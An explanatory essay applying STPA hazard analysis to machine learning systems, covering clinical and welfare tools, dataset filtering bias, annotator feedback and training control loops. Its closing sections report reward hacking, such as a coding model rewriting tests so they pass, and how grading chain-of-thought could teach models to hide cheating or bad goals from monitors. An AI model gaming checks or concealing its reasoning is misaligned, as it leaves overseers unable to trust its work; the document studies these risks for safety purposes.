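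A refrigerator's thermostat always controls the compressor, but in a machine learning system a part's place in the hierarchy can depend on a rule that somebody made about how to use it. The Dutch model for late-onset sepsis is an example. Late-onset sepsis is an infection that develops in newborns after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it only once it is advanced. The model is meant to raise an alarm before a physician suspects anything.

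If the physician is free to ignore the alarm, the physician is at the top of the diagram and the alarm travels up as feedback. The diagram then has two control actions, both the physician's: ordering a blood test, and diagnosing and treating the infant. If the physician must follow the alarm, the warning system moves above the physician and the alarm travels down as a third control action, although the software and its output are unchanged.

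When analysts treat the alarm as feedback, a false alarm is one possible reason for a physician's mistake. Reclassifying the alarm as a control action requires them to take it through STPA's four categories and ask what happens if it does not sound for a sick infant, sounds for a healthy one, comes too late, or sounds so often that physicians stop listening.

The analysts imagined the compulsory alarm. The actual model ran in shadow mode, producing predictions that clinicians did not act on. Hospital management appears in neither diagram, but it could be added. The physician must obey the alarm only because somebody at the hospital issued an order, and that person could withdraw it. In Leveson's terms, that person controls the physician too. An analyst who traces control only as far as the alarm may recommend a better threshold without asking who would hear about it if the order worked badly.

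The insulin pump is less ambiguous. The learning agent decides how much insulin to give and when, the pump delivers it, and a glucose monitor sends readings back to the agent. No person approves a dose, and the patient has no direct way to send feedback to the pump or the agent. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon classify the glucose monitor as a controller, which is odd, since it measures the patient and constrains nothing. As a result, a faulty reading appears both on their list of unsafe control actions and among the explanations for unsafe doses. The duplication does little harm here, but it shows that two careful analysts could classify the same device differently.

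### How often analysts look at development

Before this work, analysts had used STPA on many systems that contain machine learning, but mostly to study those systems in use. For *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) searched for papers that combined the two subjects, and their search returned 144. They kept the 59 in which STPA was more than a passing mention, and cut these to 31 after closer reading. The 31 papers were published between 2015 and 2023. The review's table shows that all of them modeled operation, and only two, a 2018 paper and a 2020 paper on autonomous vehicles, also modeled development.

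The search terms partly explain the result. Qi and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for STPA or STAMP together with machine learning, learning-enabled systems, or robotics and autonomous systems. This search finds many papers on cars, ships and robots, whose engineers already used STPA to study the machines in operation. It does not include the text-to-image study from the same year. The count is therefore good evidence about engineers of autonomous machines but weaker evidence about everyone else.

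Qi and colleagues consider the gap serious. They argue that information from operation is normally enough to find why an ordinary component failed, but that the cause of a learned component's failure may be in the data, the architecture or the training. They proposed an extension called DeepSTPA to cover those stages.

At least two papers from 2025 apply the approach to the most capable AI systems. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends that AI companies name their hazard analysis method in their published safety frameworks. It suggests that companies without a method first try STPA on something narrow, to see how much effort it takes and what it finds. Someone who already works in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks, then build an accurate control structure with details from colleagues who know the system's design and deployment, and reuse parts of it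 in later analyses. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* applies the same four steps to the case in which people lose control of an AI system.

### A language tool at the Aerospace Corporation

*Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyzes one of the Aerospace Corporation's own tools. The company is a US nonprofit that advises government space programs. The tool searches line managers' end-of-week reports on their customers for problems that affect several customers at once, such as a shortage of supplies at launch sites. One model picks out passages with a negative tone. A second compares them across customers, and if two are at least 65% similar, the tool passes them to a person as a possible shared risk.

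Crombie and Byrne drew an overall control structure and then 13 smaller ones inside it. To build the smaller ones, they wrote down the safety constraint that would prevent each hazard, asked what could enforce it, and drew the control loop. Their slides show two of the 13.

In one control loop, the model's developer is the controller, and the hazard is that the tool flags too many harmless reports. The developer knows the tool's permitted and current false alarm rates, sets the criteria for tuning, and receives the training results as feedback.

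The other loop contains no software. Its hazard is that managers leave bad news out of their weekly reports, so even a perfect model would find nothing. The controller is the Corporate Chief Engineer's Office, which sponsored the tool. The office trains managers to report problems, and its feedback is the number and source of the negative items they submit. This feedback is ambiguous because a month with few negative items could mean that little went wrong or that managers have stopped being candid. A pipeline diagram would omit this loop and show the weekly reports only as the input.

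The analysis produced 69 loss scenarios for unsafe decisions, although the subtotals on the same slide add up to 83. In another 86 scenarios, the decision is sound but something goes wrong in carrying it out or in the process it is meant to affect. The analysis led to more than 100 proposed remedies, many of them about staffing, procedures, reviews and maintenance plans. The slides don't report how many the company adopted.

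Crombie and Byrne were also less strict than the *STPA Handbook*. Their list of hazards includes malicious code hidden in an open-source model, which is a cause and normally belongs in the fourth step. Their work is still evidence that people inside an organization can draw the control loops around a real AI tool, including those that run through management. In a second analysis, of a system that finds faint objects in infrared images, Crombie and Byrne concentrated on technical faults and said less about development.

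### The levels above the developer

Leveson's structures cover whole industries, but the AI structures described so far go no higher than a company office. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon acknowledge that they did not set out to cover governance. None of the AI structures includes a board of directors, even though a board can replace the chief executive and usually depends on that executive for much of its information. Customers are nearly absent too. The filmmaker's client constrains the filmmaker, but that diagram leaves out the company that made the image generator.

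*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) maps the upper levels in more detail, but for a much simpler tool. The tool, Avola, helps caseworkers in a Dutch city, given an invented name in the paper, decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. It is listed in the city's public register of algorithms, which has 18 in use and two retired. Avola applies rules that people wrote from the text of the law, so it involves no machine learning.

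The researchers drew a first map of the people and institutions around Avola, mainly from the register. They printed it on large sheets and asked others to correct it. Eight people took part in the study: four from the city, two from civil society organizations, and two from the ombudsman's office, which investigates citizens' complaints. Six of them annotated maps, which the researchers merged into one and used for an STPA.

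City staff supplied most of the map's upper levels. The aldermen commission both Avola and the register. Before a system goes into use, they receive the results of its risk assessments and approve or reject the system. The aldermen answer to the city council, and the interior ministry and the two houses of parliament are above the council on the map.

Other actors have less direct influence. The council appoints the municipal ombudsman, and the city has to cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Civil society organizations have no formal authority, so they try to influence those who do. They clearly illustrate Leveson and Thomas's warning that being able to provoke a reaction does not make someone a controller. Auditors are often in a similar position, since somebody else has to act on their findings. De Troya and colleagues recount that the Court of Auditors in Rotterdam examined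 that city's register and concluded that it was unclear whom the register should inform.

Feedback is the weak point in the map. The public register lists only that the city has carried out a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment of Avola. The researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment. Its answer to the question of how the city measures Avola's errors is that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The aldermen rely on such assessments for their decision. The city sends incident reports to the company that built Avola, but nobody tracks error rates, so the city may handle complaints one at a time and never notice a pattern.

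Like the sepsis alarm, Avola officially only advises, and the caseworker decides. But one participant from civil society pointed out that the register could not convey the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and colleagues who check the quality of decisions may require them to justify any departure from Avola's advice. Under enough pressure of this kind, advice works much like an order, even though the rules have not changed.

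Regulators are a further level of control. Since August 2026, for example, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can get feedback by demanding documents from a model's developer and by evaluating the model itself. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can impose fines. The developer writes the documents, so the Commission has the same problem with them as the aldermen had, but its own evaluations give it a second source of feedback that the aldermen lacked. An order to withdraw a model does not remove copies of its weights that other people have already downloaded.

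### The published structures side by side

The table compares eight of these structures. Some people and programs appear in two columns because they are controlled from above and also control something else.

| System and boundary | Controllers | Controlled processes | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator: from source datasets to training set | Responsible ML team, product team, automated filter | Product team, filter, source data | How the sources were obtained; lawyers |
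| Image generator: several models combined in a demo | Responsible ML team, product team, the three models | Prompt filter, image model, output filter | Evaluation; design of the image model |
| Image generator: a storyboard for a client | Client, filmmaker, viewer, demo, video | Filmmaker, demo, viewer | The developer; all other uses |
| Sepsis alarm: development | Data scientist or development team | Model selection, tuning, simulation | Hospital management; any power for the physician |
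| Sepsis alarm: clinical use | Physician; also the alarm, if compulsory | Laboratory, patient; also the physician, if the alarm is compulsory | Nurses, parents, hospital management |
| Insulin pump: automatic dosing | Learning agent, pump, glucose monitor | Pump, patient | Physician and caregiver (in a separate diagram) |
| Aerospace language tool: from weekly reports to flagged risks | Chief Engineer's Office, tool designers | Line managers, the models and their tuning | Makers of the open-source model |
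| Welfare tool: from caseworker to parliament | Parliament, ministry, council, aldermen, caseworkers | City departments, Avola, decisions on benefits | Developers and benefit applicants as participants |

No row includes both the training of a model and a board or regulator. The only structure that includes parliament is for a program that learns nothing from data, and it shows little about how the program was made. The image generator most resembles the products of today's large AI companies, but people outside the product teams constructed its control structure from interviews and public documents. Staff at such a company could correct it quickly, because they know whether their responsible ML team can stop a release or only object to it.

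## Collecting, filtering and labeling data

A large training set contains more records than anyone could read. Filters and hired labelers make most of the decisions about individual records, and the teams above them work from summaries, such as how many records are left after filtering.

Rismani and colleagues drew a control structure for an image generator's training data. It has two human controllers, the responsible ML team and the product team, and one automated controller, the filters. The researchers analyzed four of the six control actions in the diagram: the responsible ML team's requirements for filtering and for the properties of the dataset, and the product team's design of new filters and choice of thresholds. They did not analyze the other two, which concern the collection of source data.

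### Three hazards and 22 unsafe control actions

Each hazard is a fault in the finished dataset. The table shows which of the study's six losses each hazard could lead to, first in the 2023 study and then in the later version by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon.

| Hazard: the training set... | Losses in 2023 | Losses in the later version |
|---|---|---|
| contains low-quality pairs of images and captions | Creativity, efficiency, quality, reputation | The same four |
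| contains harmful content | Accessibility, quality, reputation | Diversity, accessibility, reputation |
| is not diverse in what it represents | Diversity, accessibility, efficiency, reputation | Creativity, diversity, accessibility, reputation |

Both versions are defensible, because harmful images can lower the quality of a dataset and also drive some groups of users away. But these links between hazards and losses are judgments, so a team should not treat a missing link as proof that a hazard cannot cause that loss.

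The researchers then listed 22 unsafe control actions and linked each one to at least one hazard, as STPA requires. They take this as a sign that STPA reveals how performance problems and social risks are connected, but the requirement guaranteed the result. A more informative result is that a single action can lead to all three hazards, as happens when the responsible ML team gives its filtering requirements too late.

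That is one of only two unsafe control actions from this scope that the 2023 paper prints. In the other, the product team designs a filter to remove non-English text, but it removes so much data that the dataset is too small. The researchers linked this second action only to low-quality pairs. They could also have linked it to poor diversity, because the English text the filter removes by mistake is unlikely to be a random sample of English.

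Outsiders cannot check the remaining 20 because the appendix table labeled as the full list for data processing instead contains actions for the public demo's filters. The later summary by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon does describe the main patterns, including missing requirements, filters that remove too much or too little, and narrow assumptions about what counts as harmful.

### Why the requirements come late

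If the requirements arrive after the product team has processed the data, the team has to either redo the work or train on the data it already has. Rismani and colleagues suggest that published research seldom discusses such problems because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

The loss scenarios give several explanations. The responsible ML team may have too many reviews to do at once, so the product team goes ahead with default or outdated filters. The company may have no policy for deciding the requirements, so the responsible ML team has to brainstorm them each time. Or everyone may assume that the launch date takes priority.

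The delay can also start with the product team. The responsible ML team needs to know what the product is for and who will use it, and only the product team can tell them. If that information comes late, they must wait or use generic guidelines, which may exclude images that matter to the eventual users.

The right remedy depends on the explanation. Hiring more reviewers would help an overloaded team, but not one waiting for a description of the product. A rule that nobody may train on a dataset without the responsible ML team's approval would cover both cases, but it would delay launches.

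Such a rule would also supply missing feedback. In the later version of the diagram, a responsible AI analyst gives requirements to product managers, who pass them on to data scientists, but the data scientists send no feedback to the analyst. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest a formal approval step for data quality.

### A filter that removes new words

The researchers also applied FMEA to the six filtering steps and found 22 ways the steps could fail (coincidentally the same as the number of unsafe control actions). In six of these the filter removes too little, in six it removes too much, in six it fails completely, and in four it behaves in an unintended way.

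One of the unintended behaviors is that the filter for non-English text may remove English words that are new or that only particular social groups use. A language filter compares text with the English that its designers had in mind or trained it on. In control terms, its process model represents English as certain speakers used it at one time. A caption full of recent slang matches that model poorly, so the filter discards both the caption and its image.

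The image generator then has few or no examples of what the word refers to, and an artist who uses the word in a prompt gets a worse picture. New words often come from historically marginalized groups, so the filter could make the product less useful to artists from those groups. The STPA revealed the same problem, which Rismani and colleagues believed nobody had publicly discussed for image generators.

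Detection has a large effect on the FMEA scores (severity × occurrence × detection) for the filter that removes sensitive data. Omitting the filter scores 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. A filter that misses some sensitive data scores 9 × 7 × 5 = 315, mainly because a weak filter is more likely than a missing one and harder to notice. A filter that also removes harmless data scores 8 × 7 × 2 = 112.

The detection score of 2 for removing harmless data looks optimistic. It is based on the model developers monitoring how much data the filter removes, but they can't tell from the amount what was in the removed records.

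### An invented example

In this invented example, a company has 1,000,000 captioned images, of which 20,000 are harmful. Its filter removes 95% of the harmful images and 3% of the good ones. Among the good images, 10,000 have captions in one dialect, and the filter removes 30% of those.

| Records | Before filtering | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20,000 | 19,000 | 95% |
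| Good, in the dialect | 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% |
| Good, all others | 970,000 | 26,400 | 2.7% |
| All good records | 980,000 | 29,400 | 3% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 48,400 | 4.8% |

The dataset keeps 1,000 harmful records and loses 29,400 good ones. The overall error rate of 3% does not show that the rate is higher for the dialect. Without the dialect, the rate would be 2.7%, and few people would investigate such a small difference.

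A product team that counts only removed records does not know that the filter removes 3% of the good ones. The team sees 48,400 removals, which seems reasonable for a cautious filter meant to catch 20,000 harmful records, even though more than 60% of the removed records were good.

Checking the finished dataset doesn't help much either. About one record in 950 is harmful, so a reviewer who looks at 1,000 random records should expect to find one, and has roughly a one-in-three chance of finding none. The reviewer also can't find the dialect records that were removed from the dataset.

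The product team therefore needs feedback on how the filter affects particular groups of records. A random sample of 500 records from the source data would contain only about five in the dialect. The team could instead pick out 500 good dialect records before filtering and run the filter on them. It would remove about 150, so the team could estimate that the filter removes 30% of good dialect records, give or take four points.

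This test takes little effort, but somebody has to think of the dialect beforehand. The responsible ML team could name the dialect in its requirements for the dataset's properties, and should also see the test results. If the product team raises the threshold, so that the filter discards a record only at higher confidence, the filter will keep more dialect records but also more harmful ones. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but choosing the threshold is partly an ethical decision, and in this control structure the product team makes it. The responsible ML team can influence that decision only through its requirements, for example by limiting the share of good records that the filter may remove from any one group.

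### What filters do to a real dialect

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested how 16 automated filters treat African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. They ran the filters on web text in this variety and on an equal number of texts in White Mainstream English, the variety common on Wikipedia. Thirteen filters, including ones that detect language or toxicity, were more likely to remove African American Language. The comparison uses average scores, so the number of texts a developer would lose depends on the threshold for removal.

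Their counts for C4, a public collection of web text, closely resemble the invented example. One version of C4 leaves out documents that contain words on a block list, and another keeps them. The block list reduced the collection from about 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. The number of documents that a classifier identified as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

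That 37% is uncertain because the classifier often made mistakes. Three native speakers checked a sample of the texts it selected and found recognizable features of African American Language in fewer than half of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Any developer who wants to monitor how a filter affects a dialect faces the same problem, because the tool that identifies the dialect also makes mistakes.

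As its designers intended, the block list also removed many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate for a model to produce or likely to reinforce stereotypes. The speakers still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate.

Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Most of the filters were more likely to keep transcripts of natural conversation than song lyrics and social media posts, but such transcripts are rare online. A developer could correct every filter and still have very little everyday African American speech. The first scope of the text-to-image study could not have revealed this kind of problem, because it covered only the steps after someone had chosen the source datasets.

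### Labelers as controllers and sensors

In practice, unlike in the invented example, a person usually has to decide which records are harmful by following written guidelines. The guidelines are a control action, and the labeler is the process they control. The labeler is also a controller, because the label determines what the model will learn from the record. Finally, the labeler is a sensor, because developers who cannot look at every image rely on the labels to know what the dataset contains.

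Labeling guidelines can fail by being too vague or too long. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study about data for self-driving cars, notes that labelers may differ in how they interpret an instruction to mark only the visible parts of an object. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one participant complained that the guidelines never strictly defined which pedestrians were "relevant", while another said that labelers should not have to read 140 pages. Labelers often did not know what the data was for, so they had no good basis for judging what was relevant.

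Labeling guidelines also change during the work as developers add rules for odd cases. *RE for AI in Practice* lists reliance on outdated instructions among the resulting problems. Two labelers can then disagree because they are following different versions of the guidelines.

The interview questions for researchers in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) use "mismatch" for any label that the researcher would not want. Some mismatches are errors, where the labeler did not follow the guidelines. Others come from ambiguity, where the guidelines allow more than one correct answer. Correcting the labeler fixes an error, but ambiguity requires a change to the guidelines, so a research team that treats every mismatch as an error will keep correcting labelers for faults in its own guidelines.

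Another interview question is whether mismatches are acceptable if the resulting model still predicts well. One reason for caution is that people often label the test data under the same guidelines as the training data, so the model can score highly by reproducing the mismatch.

### What agreement can and cannot show

The usual feedback on labeling is how often labelers agree. Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two people label the same 1,000 images and each marks 50 as harmful, but only 10 images are marked by both. They still agree on 920 images, or 92%, because neither marked 910 of them as harmful.

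Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each marked 5% of the images at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). With an observed agreement of 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

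Low agreement between annotators can reflect differences in perspective rather than careless work. The three native speakers in the study by Deas and colleagues had all studied linguistics. They agreed well on whether a text had features of African American Language (κ = 0.747), but hardly at all on whether a model should produce it (0.188) or whether it reinforced stereotypes (−0.021). Deas and colleagues attribute the low agreement to personal perspective and see it as a reason to involve more speakers in development. A developer who kept only the majority vote would not see this disagreement.

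Disagreements among labelers can also improve the guidelines. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a project in which people labeled sentences for prejudice against autistic people. The researchers used the labelers' disagreements to revise their definitions and labeling scheme. They also found that people who labeled together felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist", so discussing labels may change them as well as clarify them.

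High agreement among labelers is weak evidence that the labels are right, because labelers who follow the same bad rule will agree. The Dutch warning system for infections in newborns has a related problem that agreement rates would not reveal. Its developers sorted hospital records by whether the infant had late-onset sepsis. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon list mislabeled records as one hazard and, as another, information that exists only because a physician already suspected sepsis. For example, if physicians order a certain test mainly when they suspect an infection, the model can learn to detect the physicians' suspicion instead of the illness, and would then do well on old records but be of little use as an early warning.

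A physician would probably notice this quickly. One of the loss scenarios is that the data team never asked one.

### When a contractor does the labeling

A labeler's question is often the first sign that a guideline is unclear. If a contractor employs the labelers, the question may have to go through one of the contractor's managers before it reaches anyone who can change the guideline.

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared the two arrangements over about a year at IBM. The task was harder than ordinary labeling. Annotators wrote conversations to test chatbots that answer from a collection of documents, checked the passages the chatbots had found, and corrected their answers. Seven annotators worked at IBM and could message or call the researchers. Another 40 worked through an annotation company,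 and the researchers could reach them only through an intermediary, who received answers in batches and decided how to pass them on.

In a pilot, internal and external annotators both wrote conversations that were too easy for the chatbot. The internal annotators had to correct an average of 1.5 answers per conversation, and the external annotators 1.1. After the researchers asked both groups for harder conversations, the averages rose to 7.0 for the internal group and 3.0 for the external group. A later review kept 110 of 127 internal conversations (87%) and 173 of 251 external ones (69%).

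Direct contact probably explains only part of this gap. The internal group's conversations were also longer (7.6 questions against 4.2), so the difference per question is much smaller (0.92 corrections against 0.71). The internal annotators were mostly more experienced. IBM paid them by the hour, while the external annotators earned money only for accepted conversations and so had less reason to write long ones. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that pay may have affected quality.

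The similar pilot results somewhat support their explanation, because the difference in experience existed then too. But payment per conversation would also matter more once the work became harder. The external group produced about 5,000 conversations, compared with 1,500 from the other group, and the researchers found more variety in them. A company that needs quantity and variety may reasonably accept a weaker channel.

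Developers can also repair much of the communication channel between themselves and annotators. For *SAM 3* (2025), a model that picks out objects in images, the researchers met the contractor every week, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared spreadsheet, kept a chat open, and updated the guidelines often. They report that this reduced repeated errors. *MENLO* (2025), a project on the quality of chatbot answers in 47 languages, held two or three live question sessions a week for its expert annotators and one for the contractor's annotators. Both groups could record difficult cases in a log. The project also compared the contractor's labels with the experts' to catch systematic errors, although this cannot catch a mistake that the experts also make.

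### Datasets that outlast the people who made them

Even these channels usually close when the dataset is finished. Model developers often train on data that a different group collected and processed earlier, and Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found that missing feedback between the two groups was a common cause of trouble in their case studies. The developers may not know why the dataset's makers chose a particular threshold, and the makers may never hear that it caused a problem.

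Documentation only partly replaces contact with the people who made a dataset. A later developer can learn from a published description of the filters which kinds of data the makers removed, but still cannot ask them about a strange label. A participant in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* said that datasets sometimes come without information about how people labeled them, and that every company follows its own guidelines.

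In 2021, Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues coined the term "data cascades" for data problems that compound and cause harm at later stages. Their study's title, "Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work", suggests one reason these problems last.

The invented filter could easily start a cascade. It removes 3,000 dialect records, and the company publishes the resulting dataset. A second company trains a model on most of the dataset and tests it on the rest. The test data contains just as little of the dialect, so the test doesn't reveal the problem. When users complain that the model misunderstands them, the second company's developers look for a fault in the training, because they have no reason to suspect a threshold that someone at another company chose years earlier.

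Reusing a dataset can spread the effects of one filtering decision widely. Some of the collections that Deas and colleagues examined include C4 and filter it further, so their users get data shaped by both the C4 block list and the newer filters.

A developer who inherits a dataset can have people relabel a sample to see where the new labels differ from the old ones. But without the original guidelines, the developer cannot tell whether the earlier labelers made mistakes or correctly followed a different rule.

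## Training

Training has two nested control loops. In the inner loop, a program called an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the model's weights. In the outer loop, people choose the optimizer's objective, watch the run, and sometimes stop it. The optimizer uses very little information. People can find out much more, but they act far more slowly than the optimizer does.

### What each loop can observe

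The optimizer is a controller in the same sense as a thermostat. It acts on the model by making small changes to the weights, and its feedback is a number. When a language model first learns from text, that number is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the next word. In reinforcement learning, it is the reward for an attempt at a task, such as fixing a bug. A simple version of the adjustment is:

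new weights = old weights + η × (r − b) × g

Here r is the reward for the attempt, and b is the average reward of recent attempts. The term g is the direction to move the weights to make the same attempt more likely, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If b is 0.4, the update makes an attempt that earns 1 more likely and one that earns 0 less likely.

The formula has no term for how the model earned its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a well-known case in which a game-playing agent received a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both behaviors earn the same r on such levels, so the reward did not favor the one the developers wanted.

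The people in the outer loop choose the reward, the environment where the model practices, and settings such as η, which engineers call hyperparameters. They can also do things the optimizer cannot, such as moving the coin or reading what the model wrote. But a run produces far more attempts than anyone can read, so they rely heavily on averages.

If a coding model earns 1 whenever its program passes the tests, and its average reward is 0.7, it may be solving 70% of its tasks. It may also be rewriting the tests so that they always pass in half of its attempts, and solving only 40% of the rest (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). The chart of average reward looks the same in both cases. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, called manual monitoring the only general strategy so far against such reward hacking. The paper predicted that this strategy would scale badly, because agents had found more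 complex and less visible hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning.

### An emergency brake, from reward function to layer

Qi and colleagues designed DeepSTPA to bring these choices into the analysis. Only two of the 31 papers they surveyed modeled development. DeepSTPA keeps the usual steps of STPA and extends the control structure along two axes. The horizontal axis follows the machine learning lifecycle from data preparation through training and evaluation to deployment. The vertical axis runs from whole components down to the layers of the neural network, the successive stages of calculation inside the model.

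Their published case is a car's automatic emergency brake, in which a reinforcement learning agent decides when to brake. They began with three losses: damage to the car, damage to things around it, and injury to people. They based the control structure on another team's STPA of an emergency brake, which showed only sensors, a controller and actuators (the parts that carry out the controller's commands). To this they added the stages of development.

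In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from its own attempts, so the developer prepares an environment instead of data by designing the reward function and the simulated scenarios. In the training stage, the developer chooses the network's architecture, how often the agent tries something new instead of what has worked before, and how it stores past experience for reuse. The developer then tests the agent in simulation or in a real environment before it goes into a car.

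In the third step, Qi and colleagues split STPA's "given" category into subtypes for machine learning, such as "wrong" and "incomplete". Their examples come from several places on the diagram.

| Place on the diagram | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Environment preparation | The developer designs an incomplete reward function |
| Model training | The developer chooses a wrong hyperparameter setting |
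| Operation: the whole component | The braking component does not give the correct signal |
| Operation: a layer that extracts features | The layer's window is too large, or moves in steps that are too big, so it extracts too little information |
| Operation: the output layer | The estimated value of the chosen action differs from the true best value |

An analysis of operation alone would list the third row but not the first two, because the developer is not on the operation diagram.

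The paper calls a reward function incomplete if it leaves out secondary goals. In an invented example, a driving agent loses 100 points for a collision and otherwise scores zero. If the simulated road has no traffic behind the agent, it can get a perfect score by braking constantly. On a real road, the driver behind might run into it.

A wrong hyperparameter can cause harm even if the reward function is complete. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, so a reward n steps ahead counts for γⁿ of its full weight, where γ is a hyperparameter between 0 and 1. If the agent makes ten decisions a second, a collision three seconds away is 30 steps ahead. With γ = 0.99, the collision counts for 74% of its full weight. With γ = 0.9, it counts for only 4%, and the agent has much less incentive to brake early.

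Qi and colleagues identify causes and remedies for the problem in the last row of the table. The network estimates the future reward of each possible action, and the output layer picks the action with the highest estimate. The estimates may be poor because the agent generalizes badly to new situations, explores too little or too much, needs more examples than it got, or seldom receives a reward. The proposed remedies are standard: more varied training data, a rule for balancing exploration, reuse of stored experience, and reward shaping, in which the developer adds intermediate rewards.

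Reward shaping needs a separate analysis because a developer who adds intermediate rewards writes more of the reward function, and so has more chances to commit the unsafe action in the table's first row.

The rows about layers fit the method less well. The developer fixed the size of the layer's window before training, so the layer does not set it while the car is moving. Under the rules of the *STPA Handbook*, the window size belongs in the fourth step because it explains why the brake gave a wrong signal. The paper also attributes the first two rows to human error without examining why the developer would make the error. Perhaps nobody who understands traffic reviewed the reward function, or the simulation team and the reward team each thought the other had covered the cars behind.

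Qi and colleagues base their conclusion that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA on their own qualitative rating. They judged that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially". They also rated DeepSTPA high in cost and difficulty, and STPA low in both. The comparison involved no independent teams and no check against real failures.

They call the result unsurprising, because a diagram with more control actions produces more unsafe control actions. That is fair, but it means the result mostly reflects where they drew the system boundary. Their baseline covered only operation, but an ordinary STPA can also cover development, as Rismani and colleagues' did for data processing in the same year. The layers are more distinctive to DeepSTPA, and the case gives little evidence that they are worth the extra work.

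### Keeping the grader away from the reasoning

For large language models, part of the reward now comes from graders, which are other language models that read and score attempts. Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This text is useful feedback for the outer loop because a model that is about to cheat sometimes writes that it will, and a program that monitors the text can alert people.

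If the grader reads the model's reasoning, that reasoning can become unreliable as feedback. An attempt whose reasoning mentions cheating may score lower than one that cheats without mentioning it, and the optimizer then makes silent cheating more likely. Similarly, a hospital that paid its nurse a bonus for every temperature log without a bad reading would encourage the nurse to leave bad readings out.

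So developers need a safety constraint on the inner loop that the reward must not depend on the chain of thought. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, 2026, gives guidelines for reinforcement learning runs. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Others are to clean the training data, using both AI agents and manual review, and to avoid rewarding hacks.

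The guidelines also put controls on the people in the outer loop. Before a run continues, its managers should present a safety case, which is a structured argument about the run's risks, backed by evidence. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* from IT之家, several senior managers should review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. The managers responsible for the run should also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

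A veto is a strong control action, but the people who hold it also need feedback from outside the team that wants to continue. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, so its guidelines are better evidence of what the company thinks should happen than of what happens on every run.

### A rule broken unnoticed

OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have both accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes Anthropic's disclosures. In a risk update for its model Claude Mythos, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

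A smaller error of the same kind had already exposed some of Opus 4.6's reasoning near the end of its training, and Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process then. In control terms, the rule was sound, but nobody was getting feedback on whether the training code followed it.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let graders read models' reasoning during training. It got this feedback by building a system that detects such access and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's evidence that the error did little harm. The affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear effect of the reasoning on the scores. Its measure of how well a monitor can detect problems from the model's reasoning also stayed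 fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on this measure.

The reviewer mostly agrees, and estimates that this evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying the affected models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for these measurements to detect. Suppose a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those. That is 15 in every million attempts overall (the review gives a figure ten times too high because of a multiplication error). Over a very large training run, the model might still learn to omit such remarks without changing the overall measure.

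The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the error suppressed such remarks. If it did, the main harm would be that the developer missed a sign that the model had bad goals, though the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action in progress.

OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. All but one had more affected samples than any released model. The grading did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, but points out that others, such as rare mentions of bad goals, may change at a different rate.

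Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it, because rewards for final answers can also change the reasoning, and a model that learns from an earlier model's outputs may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. The reviewer therefore advises companies and activists not to focus too much on this one rule.

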